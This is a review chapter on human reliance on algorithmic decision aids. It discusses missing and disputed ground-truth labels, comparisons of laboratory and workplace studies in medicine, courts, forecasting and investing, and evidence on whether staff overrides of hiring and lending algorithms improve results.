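Zara's managers knew within a week how much money their prices had brought in, but they never found out what the recommended prices would have earned. Laboratory participants often get a clearer answer. Dietvorst and his colleagues had people practise forecasting students' performance and showed them how each student had done. Even when participants get no feedback, the researcher usually has the correct answers. Researchers need them because, as Benk and Miller note in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), researchers commonly judge decision aids by whether the aids improve performance or promote appropriate reliance.

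At work, people may learn the correct answer late, learn it for only some decisions, or find that experts dispute it. This makes it hard for employees to learn whether to follow a tool, and for researchers to judge whether employees should have followed it.

### Answers that come late

Errors in insulin dosing can show up in a patient's blood sugar within hours. But a radiologist who wrongly reports a mammogram as clear may not find out for at least a year, as a breast imaging manager explains in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf. By then the radiologist will have read many other mammograms and may be using a newer version of the software, so one late correction is a poor guide to whether to follow the current tool.

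A researcher who can wait a few years can deal with delayed outcomes, but some outcomes are never known. If a patient doesn't come back, for example, the diagnosis may have been right, but the patient may also have recovered despite a wrong one, or become sicker and gone to another doctor.

### Answers for some decisions only

Suppose a bank's loan officers, who have the final say, disagree with its algorithm about 100 applicants. They approve 50 whom the algorithm would refuse, and refuse 50 whom it would approve. Of the 50 they approve, 40 repay. The bank never learns whether the 50 they refused would have repaid, and the answer could completely change its view of the officers.

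| | If 15 of the 50 refused applicants would have repaid | If 45 would have repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Officers right about the people they approved | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Officers right about the people they refused | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Officers right in total | 75 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Algorithm right in total | 25 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

The bank's records would be the same in both columns. They show that the officers did well when they overrode a refusal, but not whether their overrides were better than the algorithm's advice overall.

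When earlier human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or label, researchers call it the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person. The pulmonary embolism study had a similar gap because few of its patients had a follow-up scan.

The bank might estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid by looking at approved applicants with the same credit score. If 90% of the approved applicants repaid, the estimate would be 90%. That would be too high if the officers refused applicants because of something the score left out, such as a job that was about to end.

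*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard statistical corrections often fail even when the data include everything relevant that the experts knew. One possible reason is that loan officers refuse everyone in some groups, such as people with two recent defaults, so the bank has no repayment records for those groups. The paper proposes using experts' consistency to fill some of the gaps. For example, a bank could assume that applicants whom every officer would refuse are bad risks. That is reasonable only if officers are right when they agree, which is part of what a comparison with an algorithm is meant to test.

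A bank could get better evidence by lending to a small random sample of the people its officers want to refuse, at the cost of some bad loans. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random.

### A doctor who may never learn that the machine is better

Missing outcomes also affect what decision-makers themselves can learn. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan model someone who supervises a machine, such as a doctor deciding which patients need a biopsy. The doctor and the machine each form an opinion about every patient. The doctor is unsure whether the machine is the better judge, and combines the two opinions based on how likely that seems. Only a biopsy reveals whether the patient had the disease. After each one, the doctor revises this belief about the machine by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability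 with new evidence. Without a biopsy, the belief doesn't change.

A doctor who always follows their own judgement will eventually learn whether the machine is better, because their biopsies include some that the machine recommended and some that it advised against. A doctor who always follows the machine sees results only when it recommended a biopsy, so they see its correct and false alarms but never the cases it missed or the healthy patients it rightly cleared.

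Suppose a doctor's accuracy falls between that of two possible machines. The better machine would recommend a biopsy for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, and the worse machine for 70% and 20%. If the doctor's machine recommends a biopsy and the patient has the disease, this multiplies the odds that it is the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If the patient doesn't have the disease, the recommendation halves those odds (0.1/0.2).

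If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the better machine raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. Each false alarm lowers the doctor's confidence in the machine more than a correct alarm raises it, so a doctor who follows this machine comes to trust it less, although it is better than the doctor. The doctor then returns to their own judgement, sees a wider range of cases, discovers that the machine is good and starts following it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this switching back and forth goes on forever if cases that need action are rare enough, which with these numbers means fewer than about 23% of patients.

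A worse machine can cause the opposite mistake when the disease is common. If 600 of 1,000 patients have it, the worse machine raises 420 correct alarms and 80 false ones. A doctor who follows the machine never learns about the 180 patients it missed, so the doctor's confidence in it grows and may become permanent. The doctor could also reject the machine for good after a run of bad results, so what the doctor ends up believing depends partly on luck.

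The doctor in this model learns about the machine only from cases with a biopsy result, a mistake De Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias. A more careful person could avoid it by also considering how many biopsies the machine recommends. In the example with 100 sick patients, the better machine recommends 180 biopsies and the worse one would recommend 250, so a low number is evidence that the machine is good.

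An observer who saw this doctor regularly overrule a better machine might well conclude that the doctor dislikes algorithms. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a summary from the researchers' business school, stresses that systematic overriding need not come from mistrust. The model could also help explain why the breast radiologists at Urbanside ignored their tool. Few women who attend screening have cancer, so even a good tool may produce mostly false alarms, and the radiologists had seen years of them.

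This argument is mathematical, though, so it can't show that real doctors learn this way. An experimenter could test whether people do by revealing the correct answer only when participants choose to act. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and his colleagues could not learn in this one-sided way, because anyone who practised saw every outcome.

### When experts dispute the answer

For employers, some outcomes can be missing and others disputed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes a hiring tool that learns from past candidates labelled as good or not good. An employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, and supervisors may disagree about how well its hires did.

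Disputed labels caused trouble at Urbanside, where Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in 2019 studying how 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, assessed five AI tools. The researchers observed 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews. The managers first looked at each tool's published accuracy, usually its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the disease than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One mammography tool (not the one the breast radiologists were ignoring) had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for radiologists.

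All five tools then performed poorly in the hospital's own trials. To find out why, the managers examined the labels that the developers and the hospital had used as correct answers.

| Tool's task | Developers' correct answers | Hospital's correct answers | After the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline a brain tumour | An expert's outline, revised by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist's outline | Explored further |
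| Estimate bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists | Explored further |
| Sort chest X-rays by urgency | Diagnoses from four radiologists | Agreement of two senior radiologists | Explored further |
| Find cancer on a mammogram | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's opinion | Future unclear |
| Classify a lump on breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Mostly one radiologist's opinion | Future unclear |

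Most of these answers were expert opinions, and the experts disagreed. "Is the radiologist right? We don't know!" one manager said of the general problem. Neuroradiologists had several accepted ways to outline a tumour, which gave different results. When the managers projected one of their own "correct" outlines on a screen, they argued about it at length.

How experts produced the labels also mattered. The managers discovered that radiologists who read images for the mammography tool's developers had not looked at the patients' earlier mammograms. The developers wanted a fair comparison with software that was given only the current image, but a radiologist who worked this way with real patients would be committing malpractice. The test conditions may therefore explain part of the tool's lead over radiologists.

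The right answer can depend on what the tool is for. Urbanside wanted the chest tool to move urgent cases up the queue, so its managers relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". A tool that flagged an enlarged heart would have been right under the developers' labels but wrong under the hospital's.

Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the labels recorded experts' answers, or "know-what", but not their "know-how", the practices they use to reach an answer they can defend. They recommend validating tools with measures that come closer to those practices. But a tool might reach the right answer in a different way, so the missing know-how doesn't show that the tool is wrong, though it is a good reason to test it further.

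The hospital's disappointing results don't prove that the tools were bad either. The hospital mostly checked both breast tools against one radiologist's opinion, a weaker standard than the biopsies and year-long follow-up it replaced. Suppose a tool is right in 95% of yes-or-no cases, a radiologist is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10), so the tool will appear 86% accurate when scored against the radiologist. A tool that made exactly the same mistakes as the radiologist would appear perfect.

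Some errors are obvious without a perfect standard, however. One manager complained about the brain tool's outline, "It takes half the scalp with it."

The managers went ahead with three tools whose labels rested entirely on opinion, and hesitated over the two for which biopsies could have provided better answers. These choices make sense given their alternatives. One manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that "almost anything would be an improvement". The chest tool affected only the order in which doctors read the X-rays, so its mistakes seemed tolerable. For the breast tools, the managers saw no benefit that justified the risk of new errors, and the ultrasound tool also required doctors to spend time drawing boxes on the images.

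### Measuring influence without a correct answer

Some decisions have no single correct answer, even in principle. A selective university wants strong students but also a class that meets other goals, and admissions officers can reasonably disagree about how to balance them. Lee and colleagues therefore asked whether an algorithm's score changed admissions decisions, not whether the decisions were right.

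The researchers worked with a selective American university that had stopped requiring standardized test scores during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. A model ranked all applicants by their predicted chance of admission, and the score showed which tenth of the ranking the applicant fell into. Officers could use it to decide which applications to read first, but no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone.

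Lee and colleagues built two models of similar accuracy, because deliberately lowering some applicants' scores would have been unethical. They trained one on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

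For applicants with two different scores, the researchers could then estimate what they call algorithmic sensitivity:

algorithmic sensitivity = admission rate when officers see the higher score − admission rate when they see the lower score

Because the researchers chose at random which score to show, the difference in admission rates shows the average effect of seeing the higher one. If the university admitted 40% of applicants when the higher score was shown and 30% when the lower one was, the sensitivity would be 10 percentage points. Calculating it doesn't require knowing whether the university chose well.

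Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, about 4.4% were admitted when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If officers were following the scores closely, one would expect the difference to grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, but it did not. The 3,561 applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model had a better chance of admission, but there was no clear effect among them either.

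Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out substantial sensitivity, but this depends on what counts as substantial. The data are compatible with an effect of up to about 1.07 percentage points, which would raise a 4% chance of admission by roughly a quarter. An applicant might reasonably consider that a large effect for the choice of model to have.

### What the admissions officers may have been doing

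The small difference doesn't show that the officers ignored the scores. They may have given the scores little weight, or used them but sensibly disregarded small differences. The two scores were only about 1.5 points apart on average, including applicants whose two scores were the same. Suppose officers read applications more carefully when the score was at least 7. An applicant would get that careful reading with either an 8 or a 9, so the score would matter a great deal even though changing it from one to the other had no effect. Some officers could also have followed the scores while others reacted against them, and these effects would cancel out in the average.

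The experiment also had no group of applicants without scores, so it can't show how much the scores affected admissions overall. Lee and colleagues cite a randomized trial that varied whether judges received a risk assessment before deciding whether to release defendants. It too found little overall effect on decisions.

In the admissions data, applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. Lee and colleagues treat this as a sign that the scores were meaningful inputs to the decisions, but it is weak evidence that the scores influenced them. The researchers had trained the models to predict admissions decisions, so higher-scoring applicants would probably have done better even if no officer had looked at a score.

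The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to consider, and the score did not come with a recommendation on whether to admit. Kentucky's judges became more lenient when a recommendation was added to the risk level they could already see. Admissions officers might likewise have responded more strongly to a label such as "recommend admission", but the experiment did not test this.

### What too much or too little reliance can mean

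Whether someone relied on advice too much or too little usually depends on whether the advice was better than their own judgement. When experts dispute the correct answer, "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" make sense only relative to a particular standard. For example, doctors use more than one atlas to estimate bone age, so accepting a tool's estimate might be over-reliance according to one atlas and the right decision according to another.

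A researcher could instead judge how someone reached a decision. A radiologist who accepts a mark without looking at the scan has relied on it uncritically, whether or not the mark is correct. Malpractice law works in a similar way. Lebovitz and colleagues report that radiologists can defend themselves against a claim by showing that they followed professional practice. But if a tool is much better than its users, they could still make better decisions by accepting its output blindly than by checking it carefully.

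Algorithmic sensitivity can be measured without knowing the correct answer, but it does not necessarily indicate over-reliance, because any sensible use of an imperfect score involves some sensitivity. Two parents with slightly inaccurate thermometers may make different decisions about calling a doctor, and neither is necessarily relying on the thermometer too much. Still, a university would struggle to justify a decision that depended on which of two equally good models it happened to run, so it would have to decide how much arbitrary variation to accept.

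Low sensitivity doesn't establish under-reliance either, because officers who wisely ignored small differences between scores would produce the same result as officers who ignored useful information.

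## What happens when the same task is studied in the laboratory and at work?

Admissions officers differ from people who count heads online in their training, task, tool and employer, so any of these could explain a difference in how the two groups use advice. A matched comparison, in which researchers study the same task in the laboratory and at work, tests more directly whether a finding holds elsewhere (its external validity).

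To learn how the setting affects algorithm use, a researcher should compare the laboratory and the workplace using the same task and tool, similar people, and comparable measures.

Even when the task is identical in both settings, a difference in results shows only that something about the workplace matters. To find out what, researchers can add the suspected cause to the laboratory task.

Researchers don't often combine methods in this way. The 39 papers described in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* include 14 with paid experiments, 8 with field experiments and one with a case study. The counts for all methods add up to 51, so at most 12 papers used more than one method, and some of those may have paired an experiment with a mathematical model instead of fieldwork.

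### Insulin doses

*Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* (Lin, Kim and Tong, 2026) studied a task in the field and then used an experiment to explain the results. It started from the argument by Dietvorst and colleagues that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes than in themselves after making their own. If diabetes patients behave this way, an algorithm's mistake should reduce their use of it by more than their own mistake increases it.

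In records of 221,000 insulin dosing decisions, Lin and colleagues found that patients reduced their use of the algorithm after it made mistakes, but by less than they increased it after making mistakes themselves.

Such a difference can have a large effect over many decisions. Imagine a patient who is wrong as often as the algorithm. Each mistake by the algorithm lowers the patient's chance of using it next time by 2 percentage points, and each of the patient's own mistakes raises it by 5. The patient will end up using the algorithm about 71% of the time. At that level, the algorithm makes about 71 mistakes for every 29 by the patient, so the two effects cancel out. If the 2 and the 5 were swapped, the patient would use the algorithm about 29% of the time.

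When people in the laboratory experiment made a single decision, their reactions to mistakes favoured humans, as Dietvorst and colleagues had found. Their reactions favoured the algorithm when they made repeated decisions, which matches the patients' records.

Patients who choose their own insulin doses have no manager watching them and no colleagues to impress. The experiment didn't involve an organization either, so repetition was enough to explain the reversal without the factors ethnographers usually emphasize, such as accountability to an employer.

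It is less clear why repetition matters. Someone who decides only once has to commit, as participants did when they chose one forecaster for ten paid forecasts. A patient who gives the algorithm another chance can change their mind at the next dose, so forgiving a mistake is less risky.

But repetition doesn't always make people follow good advice. In a computer game designed by Bastani and colleagues, 1,011 people managed a virtual kitchen and had to adapt when their fastest cook left. Some received a tip from an algorithm that had analysed earlier games, to have the slow server cook twice. Others received the tip that earlier players had suggested most often, to have the server cook once. Between 24% and 48% of players followed the algorithm's tip, while 83% to 88% followed the tip from earlier players. Yet 19% of those who got the algorithm's tip found the best solution in the final round,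 compared with under 1% of everyone else.

The two tips gave different advice, so the gap doesn't show that players disliked algorithms. In *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, Lee and Sinchaisri analysed comments from the 247 players who received the algorithm's tip. Many found the tip counterintuitive. Others couldn't work out how to fit it into their plan, lost count of how often the server had cooked, or tried it once and did worse. One player who gave up after a single attempt wrote, "I don't think it was a good tip."

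A patient can take exactly the dose an algorithm recommends, but a player who tries the tip in the kitchen game also has to reorganize everyone else's work, so a bad result may come from the tip or from the new plan. Repeated use may therefore lead people to rely on a good algorithm only when they can tell which results it caused.

### Sales forecasts

A retailer's planners also repeatedly adjust an algorithm's forecasts of how much customers will buy. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments on this task. They also analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system.

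Some of the results were the same in the laboratory and at work. People responded to how well the forecasts performed, and they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from AI. The researchers think people expect more from AI and so are more disappointed when it does badly.

This doesn't contradict the insulin study. McKinley and colleagues compared reactions to two kinds of software, while Lin and colleagues compared how people react to an algorithm's mistakes and to their own. A planner could judge AI more harshly than an older model, and their own guesses more harshly than either.

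The laboratory result on algorithm type also did not carry over to the retailer. McKinley and colleagues found no reliable effect of the type of algorithm apart from its performance, but people at the retailer adjusted the AI's forecasts more than the old model's.

The workplace may not be the reason for this difference, because the retailer changed the system as well as the label. Its planners may have made larger adjustments because the new system was unfamiliar. To separate the two explanations, the retailer could have given some planners the new system without telling them it used AI.

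### Radiologists reading past cases

Another approach is to give professionals a task that closely resembles their job. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from a set of 324 past cases at Stanford. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, so they were used to working this way. Their assessments were about as good as those of the Stanford staff who had originally read the X-rays.

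The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

Some radiologists read the same 60 cases in all four ways, waiting at least two weeks before seeing a case again. This let the researchers compare each radiologist's opinions of the same X-ray with and without the AI. Others read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it. The researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

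By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing clinical histories did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they hadn't ignored it. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident or they were unsure, and less accurate when the AI was unsure or they were confident. In a survey afterwards, only 16% described the AI as inaccurate, so distrust is not an obvious explanation either.

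### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine their own evidence with the AI's:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from own evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the patient has the condition than when the patient does not. Someone who combines the evidence correctly has *b* and *d* equal to 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own evidence, which the researchers call automation neglect.

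They found automation neglect among the radiologists, who also made the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, should multiply the odds by 9. A radiologist who gave the prediction full weight would reach odds of 9 to 4, or 69%. One who gave it half weight (*b* = 0.5, *d* = 1) would multiply the odds by only 3 and reach 43%.

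But suppose the radiologist has already noticed most of what the AI detected, so its prediction should only double the odds. The correct probability is then 33%. The radiologist who reached 43% has moved too far, even though they gave the AI only half weight.

If automation neglect were the only mistake, the radiologists would lose part of the AI's benefit but still do better with it than without it. But double-counting shared evidence can make a diagnosis worse. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

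*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports another experiment that found automation neglect. Its participants received qualitative recommendations instead of exact probabilities, so the mistake doesn't seem to depend on presenting the advice as a number.

### Why the hospital records are not a fair match

Hospital records show that the radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed accepted 84% of their software's warnings about lung clots. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment, because a radiologist can give a warning too little weight and still agree with it. Suppose a radiologist thinks a clot is as likely as not, and a warning should multiply the odds by 9. Full weight would raise the probability to 90% and half weight to 75%, and the radiologist would probably report a clot either way.

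The two studies also differ in much more than their setting.

| | Experiment | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| What radiologists examined | One chest X-ray per patient | Hundreds of CT images per patient |
| AI's output | Probabilities of several conditions | Clot or no clot, with a picture of any suspicious area |
| Measure | Change in estimated probabilities | Agreement with the final diagnosis |
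| Correct answer | Average opinion of five specialists | Unknown for most patients |
| Experience with the tool | Training with 50 examples | Up to five years of use |
| Consequences for patients | None | Possible treatment or a missed clot |

The difference in images may be especially important. The radiologists in the experiment had only one image, and the researchers had chosen patients with no earlier X-rays. Their situation was therefore more like that of Urbanside's bone-age radiologists than that of its lung radiologists, who could check an AI's marks against other evidence. Automation neglect might be weaker where doctors can check the AI's output this way, even if the doctors are no different.

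A fairer comparison would use the clot-detection software in both places. Radiologists from that hospital system could estimate the probability of a clot in past scans, once without the software's warning and once with it. At work, they could record their estimates for new scans before and after the warning appeared. If they gave the warnings more weight at work, the difference could not be due to their profession or the tool.

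### Risk scores in the laboratory and in court

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews laboratory and court studies of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a hearing. In one experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, people who saw the advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

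The 7% is a share of all cases, including any where participants already agreed with the algorithm, so the advice may have changed a larger share of the disagreements.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions in real courts. Their best evidence comes from a randomized trial (n = 1,891) of the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates a defendant's risk from nine factors. Judges who received the assessment followed its recommendations 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ detectably from those in the control group.

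The 70% is an agreement rate, so it includes decisions that the judges would have made anyway. But the assessment could have improved some decisions and made others worse, so the result for errors doesn't show that it changed nothing.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often overrode its recommendations, and its influence fell over time. Overrides were related to the offender's age, marital status and employment, mostly toward leniency, and to race, with longer sentences for Black offenders.

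Less rigorous studies suggest larger effects. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used risk assessments. For a court that would otherwise lock up half of its defendants, this would mean locking up 39%, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reduction small. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

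An algorithm's recommendation can substantially affect court decisions, as it did when Kentucky's legislature told judges not to require money bail from lower-risk defendants. The "modest" effect in the review therefore applies to the tools and courts it covered, not to recommendations in general.

### Predicting a crime and sentencing a person

Laboratory and court results both suggest that algorithms have limited influence, but the causes may differ. Laboratory participants are often members of the public who only have to predict what a defendant will do. A judge also has to decide what should happen to the defendant. Suppose a risk score leads a judge to believe that a burglar is unlikely to reoffend. The judge may still choose prison because the burglary was serious, in which case the score would have changed the judge's prediction without changing the sentence.

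Judges also have more information than laboratory participants. A participant may see only a short description of the defendant's age and criminal record, while a judge may also have police reports and a statement from the victim. If the judge gives a score little weight, the reason could be better information, too much irrelevant information or a low opinion of the tool.

Feedback is another difference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that people without an algorithm predicted reoffending relatively well in an experiment that told them immediately whether each prediction was right, but considerably worse in experiments that didn't. An experimenter who provides feedback may therefore make an algorithm look less necessary than it would be in court.

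Differences in feedback might also help explain why the algorithm's influence declined with repeated use in Virginia, while repeated decisions favoured the algorithm in the insulin study. Patients soon see the effect of a dose, but judges never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The decisions, people and tools also differ, so this explanation would need its own test, such as an experiment that gives feedback to only half of its participants.

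### Advice to invest and advice not to

In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, Basu, Dennis and colleagues used two randomized experiments, a field study and interviews to examine how experts in financial technology respond to AI advice about investments. They found that advice not to invest had a significant effect on the experts' evaluations, but advice to invest did not.

The researchers explain this by distinguishing explicit knowledge, which people can write down as rules or figures, from tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. A company's debts are explicit, for example, while an investor's sense of whether its founders will cope in a crisis is largely tacit. The experts thought AI could use explicit knowledge well but were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge.

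The experts believed the AI could be right when it advised against investing, because failing an explicit test can be enough to rule an investment out. They thought it would need both explicit and tacit knowledge to recommend an investment. When the AI did recommend one, they looked more closely at the tacit criteria and often reached a different conclusion.

The experts did not respond to human advice in the same lopsided way, which counts against the simpler explanation that investors fear losses and welcome any reason to say no. Combining methods is useful here because the experiments could establish that the advice influenced evaluations, the field study could look for the pattern outside them, and the interviews could reveal what the experts believed about AI.

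This asymmetry could also make laboratory and workplace results differ even if everyone behaved the same in both. Suppose experts give a weight of 0.4 to advice not to invest and 0 to advice to invest. The average weight would be 0.20 in an experiment with equal numbers of each, but 0.36 at a company whose AI advises against nine out of ten proposals. A researcher who compared only the averages might attribute the difference to the workplace, when it came entirely from the mix of recommendations.

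### Which parts of the result carried over

An effect found in the laboratory can have the same direction at work but a different size, or the same direction and size but a different cause. None of the five comparisons establishes that all three were the same in both settings.

| Comparison | Direction | Size | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin doses | Reversed for one-shot decisions, the same for repeated ones | Not established by the matching direction | Partly: people react to mistakes, but repetition changes which side benefits |
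| Sales forecasts | The same for reactions to poor AI performance | Different for AI in general: no reliable effect in the laboratory, larger adjustments at work | Plausible, but the retailer's AI system was also new |
| Medical images | Unclear, because underweighting is compatible with high agreement | Not comparable: changes in probability against agreement rates | Untested in the hospital records |
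| Criminal risk scores | Broadly similar, with limited influence in both | Not comparable: changed predictions against court decisions and errors | Doubtful, because judges consider more than risk |
| Investment advice | The same: more influence when the AI advised against investing | Not established by the matching direction | Supported by interviews and the comparison with human advice |

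## When staff override an algorithm, are the results better or worse?

Virginia's judges and Zara's managers often overrode their tools, but that doesn't show whether they did better or worse than the tools would have. Comparing the cases where staff overrode a tool with the cases where they followed it can give the wrong answer, because staff choose which cases to override.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

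Suppose an algorithm recommends how many units of each product a shop should stock, and a buyer can change the number. The table gives invented average profits per product at two shops.

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Products where the buyer followed the tool | £50 | £40 |
| Products where the buyer overrode the tool | £30 | £60 |
| What the tool's number would have earned on the overridden products | £20 | £70 |

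Comparing the earnings of overridden products with those of the rest can give the wrong answer about whether overrides help. Shop A's buyer mostly overrides the tool for new products, which earn little at first, so the overrides look harmful even though each one raises earnings by £10. Shop B's buyer mostly overrides it for bestsellers, which would have earned a lot anyway, so the overrides look helpful even though each one reduces earnings by £10.

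A shop's records contain the first two rows but not the third. Comparing products of the same age and type would only partly help, because the buyer may have acted on something not in the records, such as a phone call from a supplier. Lenders and courts also have the selective labels problem, because they never learn how some of the people they turned down would have behaved.

### Hiring against a test

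In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li could not observe how rejected applicants would have performed, so they compared managers who often overrode a tool with managers who rarely did. They studied 15 firms with 127 locations, 97 of which introduced a job test during the study. The jobs resembled data entry, test grading and call-centre work. Applicants answered online questions about their skills, their personality and how they would handle work situations, and an algorithm rated them green (best), yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whichever applicants they preferred.

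The researchers mainly judged hires by how long they stayed. Turnover is expensive for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and had spent the first few weeks in paid training. Locations introduced the test at different times, so the researchers could separate its effect from general changes in the job market. People hired after testing began stayed just over 25% longer, or about 14% longer counting only those who had already left.

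This suggests that the test contained useful information, but managers might have done even better by sometimes overruling it. Hoffman and colleagues therefore counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the most the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs.

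For example, suppose four green, three yellow and three red applicants compete for three jobs. A manager who hires two greens and a yellow has put the yellow ahead of two unhired greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring all three reds would put each ahead of seven better-rated applicants, making the maximum of 21 exceptions. The manager's exception rate is therefore 2/21, or about 10%, compared with an actual average of 22%.

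Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average was associated with about 6% shorter job tenure. The test also helped less where managers made more exceptions. It increased tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at locations one standard deviation above average.

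The managers who overruled the test most made worse hires. They should have made the best ones if managers overruled the test only when they knew something useful, so the researchers conclude that managers often overruled it because they were biased or mistaken.

This argument holds only if the managers had similar applicants to choose from. A manager whose green applicants were unusually weak would have good reason to make exceptions, and would probably still end up with poor hires. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers at the same location whose groups of applicants were similar in size, mix of colours and share hired. They also averaged each manager's exceptions over all the groups they chose from, typically 18, so that one weak group would have little effect.

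In a later month, the firm hired some of the applicants a manager had passed over, which made it possible to compare how long they stayed with how long the manager's earlier choice stayed. Greens and yellows passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% and 12% longer, respectively, than the red applicant did. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds is therefore stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows.

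The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the pattern also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes declined offers less likely to explain the result.

Tenure is also only part of a worker's value. A manager might knowingly choose someone who works quickly but will soon leave. The researchers had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers. They could not test every other quality a manager might want, such as patience with customers. The test's developers had also used staff turnover as a key outcome, so judging exceptions by tenure favours the test.

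These results don't show that a firm should ban exceptions. Managers who made few exceptions may have made good ones, and a ban would stop those too. Exceptions may also work better in skilled jobs or teamwork, where a manager can judge qualities that an online questionnaire doesn't measure.

### Lending against a score

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment on car loans in which an algorithm's decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than people's decisions. People and the algorithm performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex. However, the experiment compared people's decisions with the algorithm's, and people who see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding might do better than either.

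*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined about 18,500 loans from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. From 2021 the company let an AI model make every decision, but the model came to reject so many applicants that it held back the company's growth. In mid-2023 the company gave loan officers the final say. An officer read the model's recommendation, talked to the applicant online for about half an hour, and chose the amount, interest rate and term. The model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved.

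After accounting for defaults, the officers' decisions earned less than the model's terms would have, by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers did better than the model on 52% of loans, but some very bad results pulled down their average.

The 0.5% is based on the researchers' estimate of what loans would have earned on the model's terms. The model suggested an amount and an interest rate even for applicants it rejected, so the figure does not measure the cost of approving people the model would have refused. The researchers assumed that borrowers would have repaid the same proportion on the model's terms, which on average meant a higher interest rate and less time to repay. But some borrowers might have gone to another lender, or defaulted because of the higher rate. The study is therefore better evidence about when officers did relatively well than about whether they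 added value overall.

Officers did better when their notes contained information the model lacked, such as an explanation of a lawsuit or a son's willingness to help pay the interest. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet a weekly target, and in the half hour before dinner.

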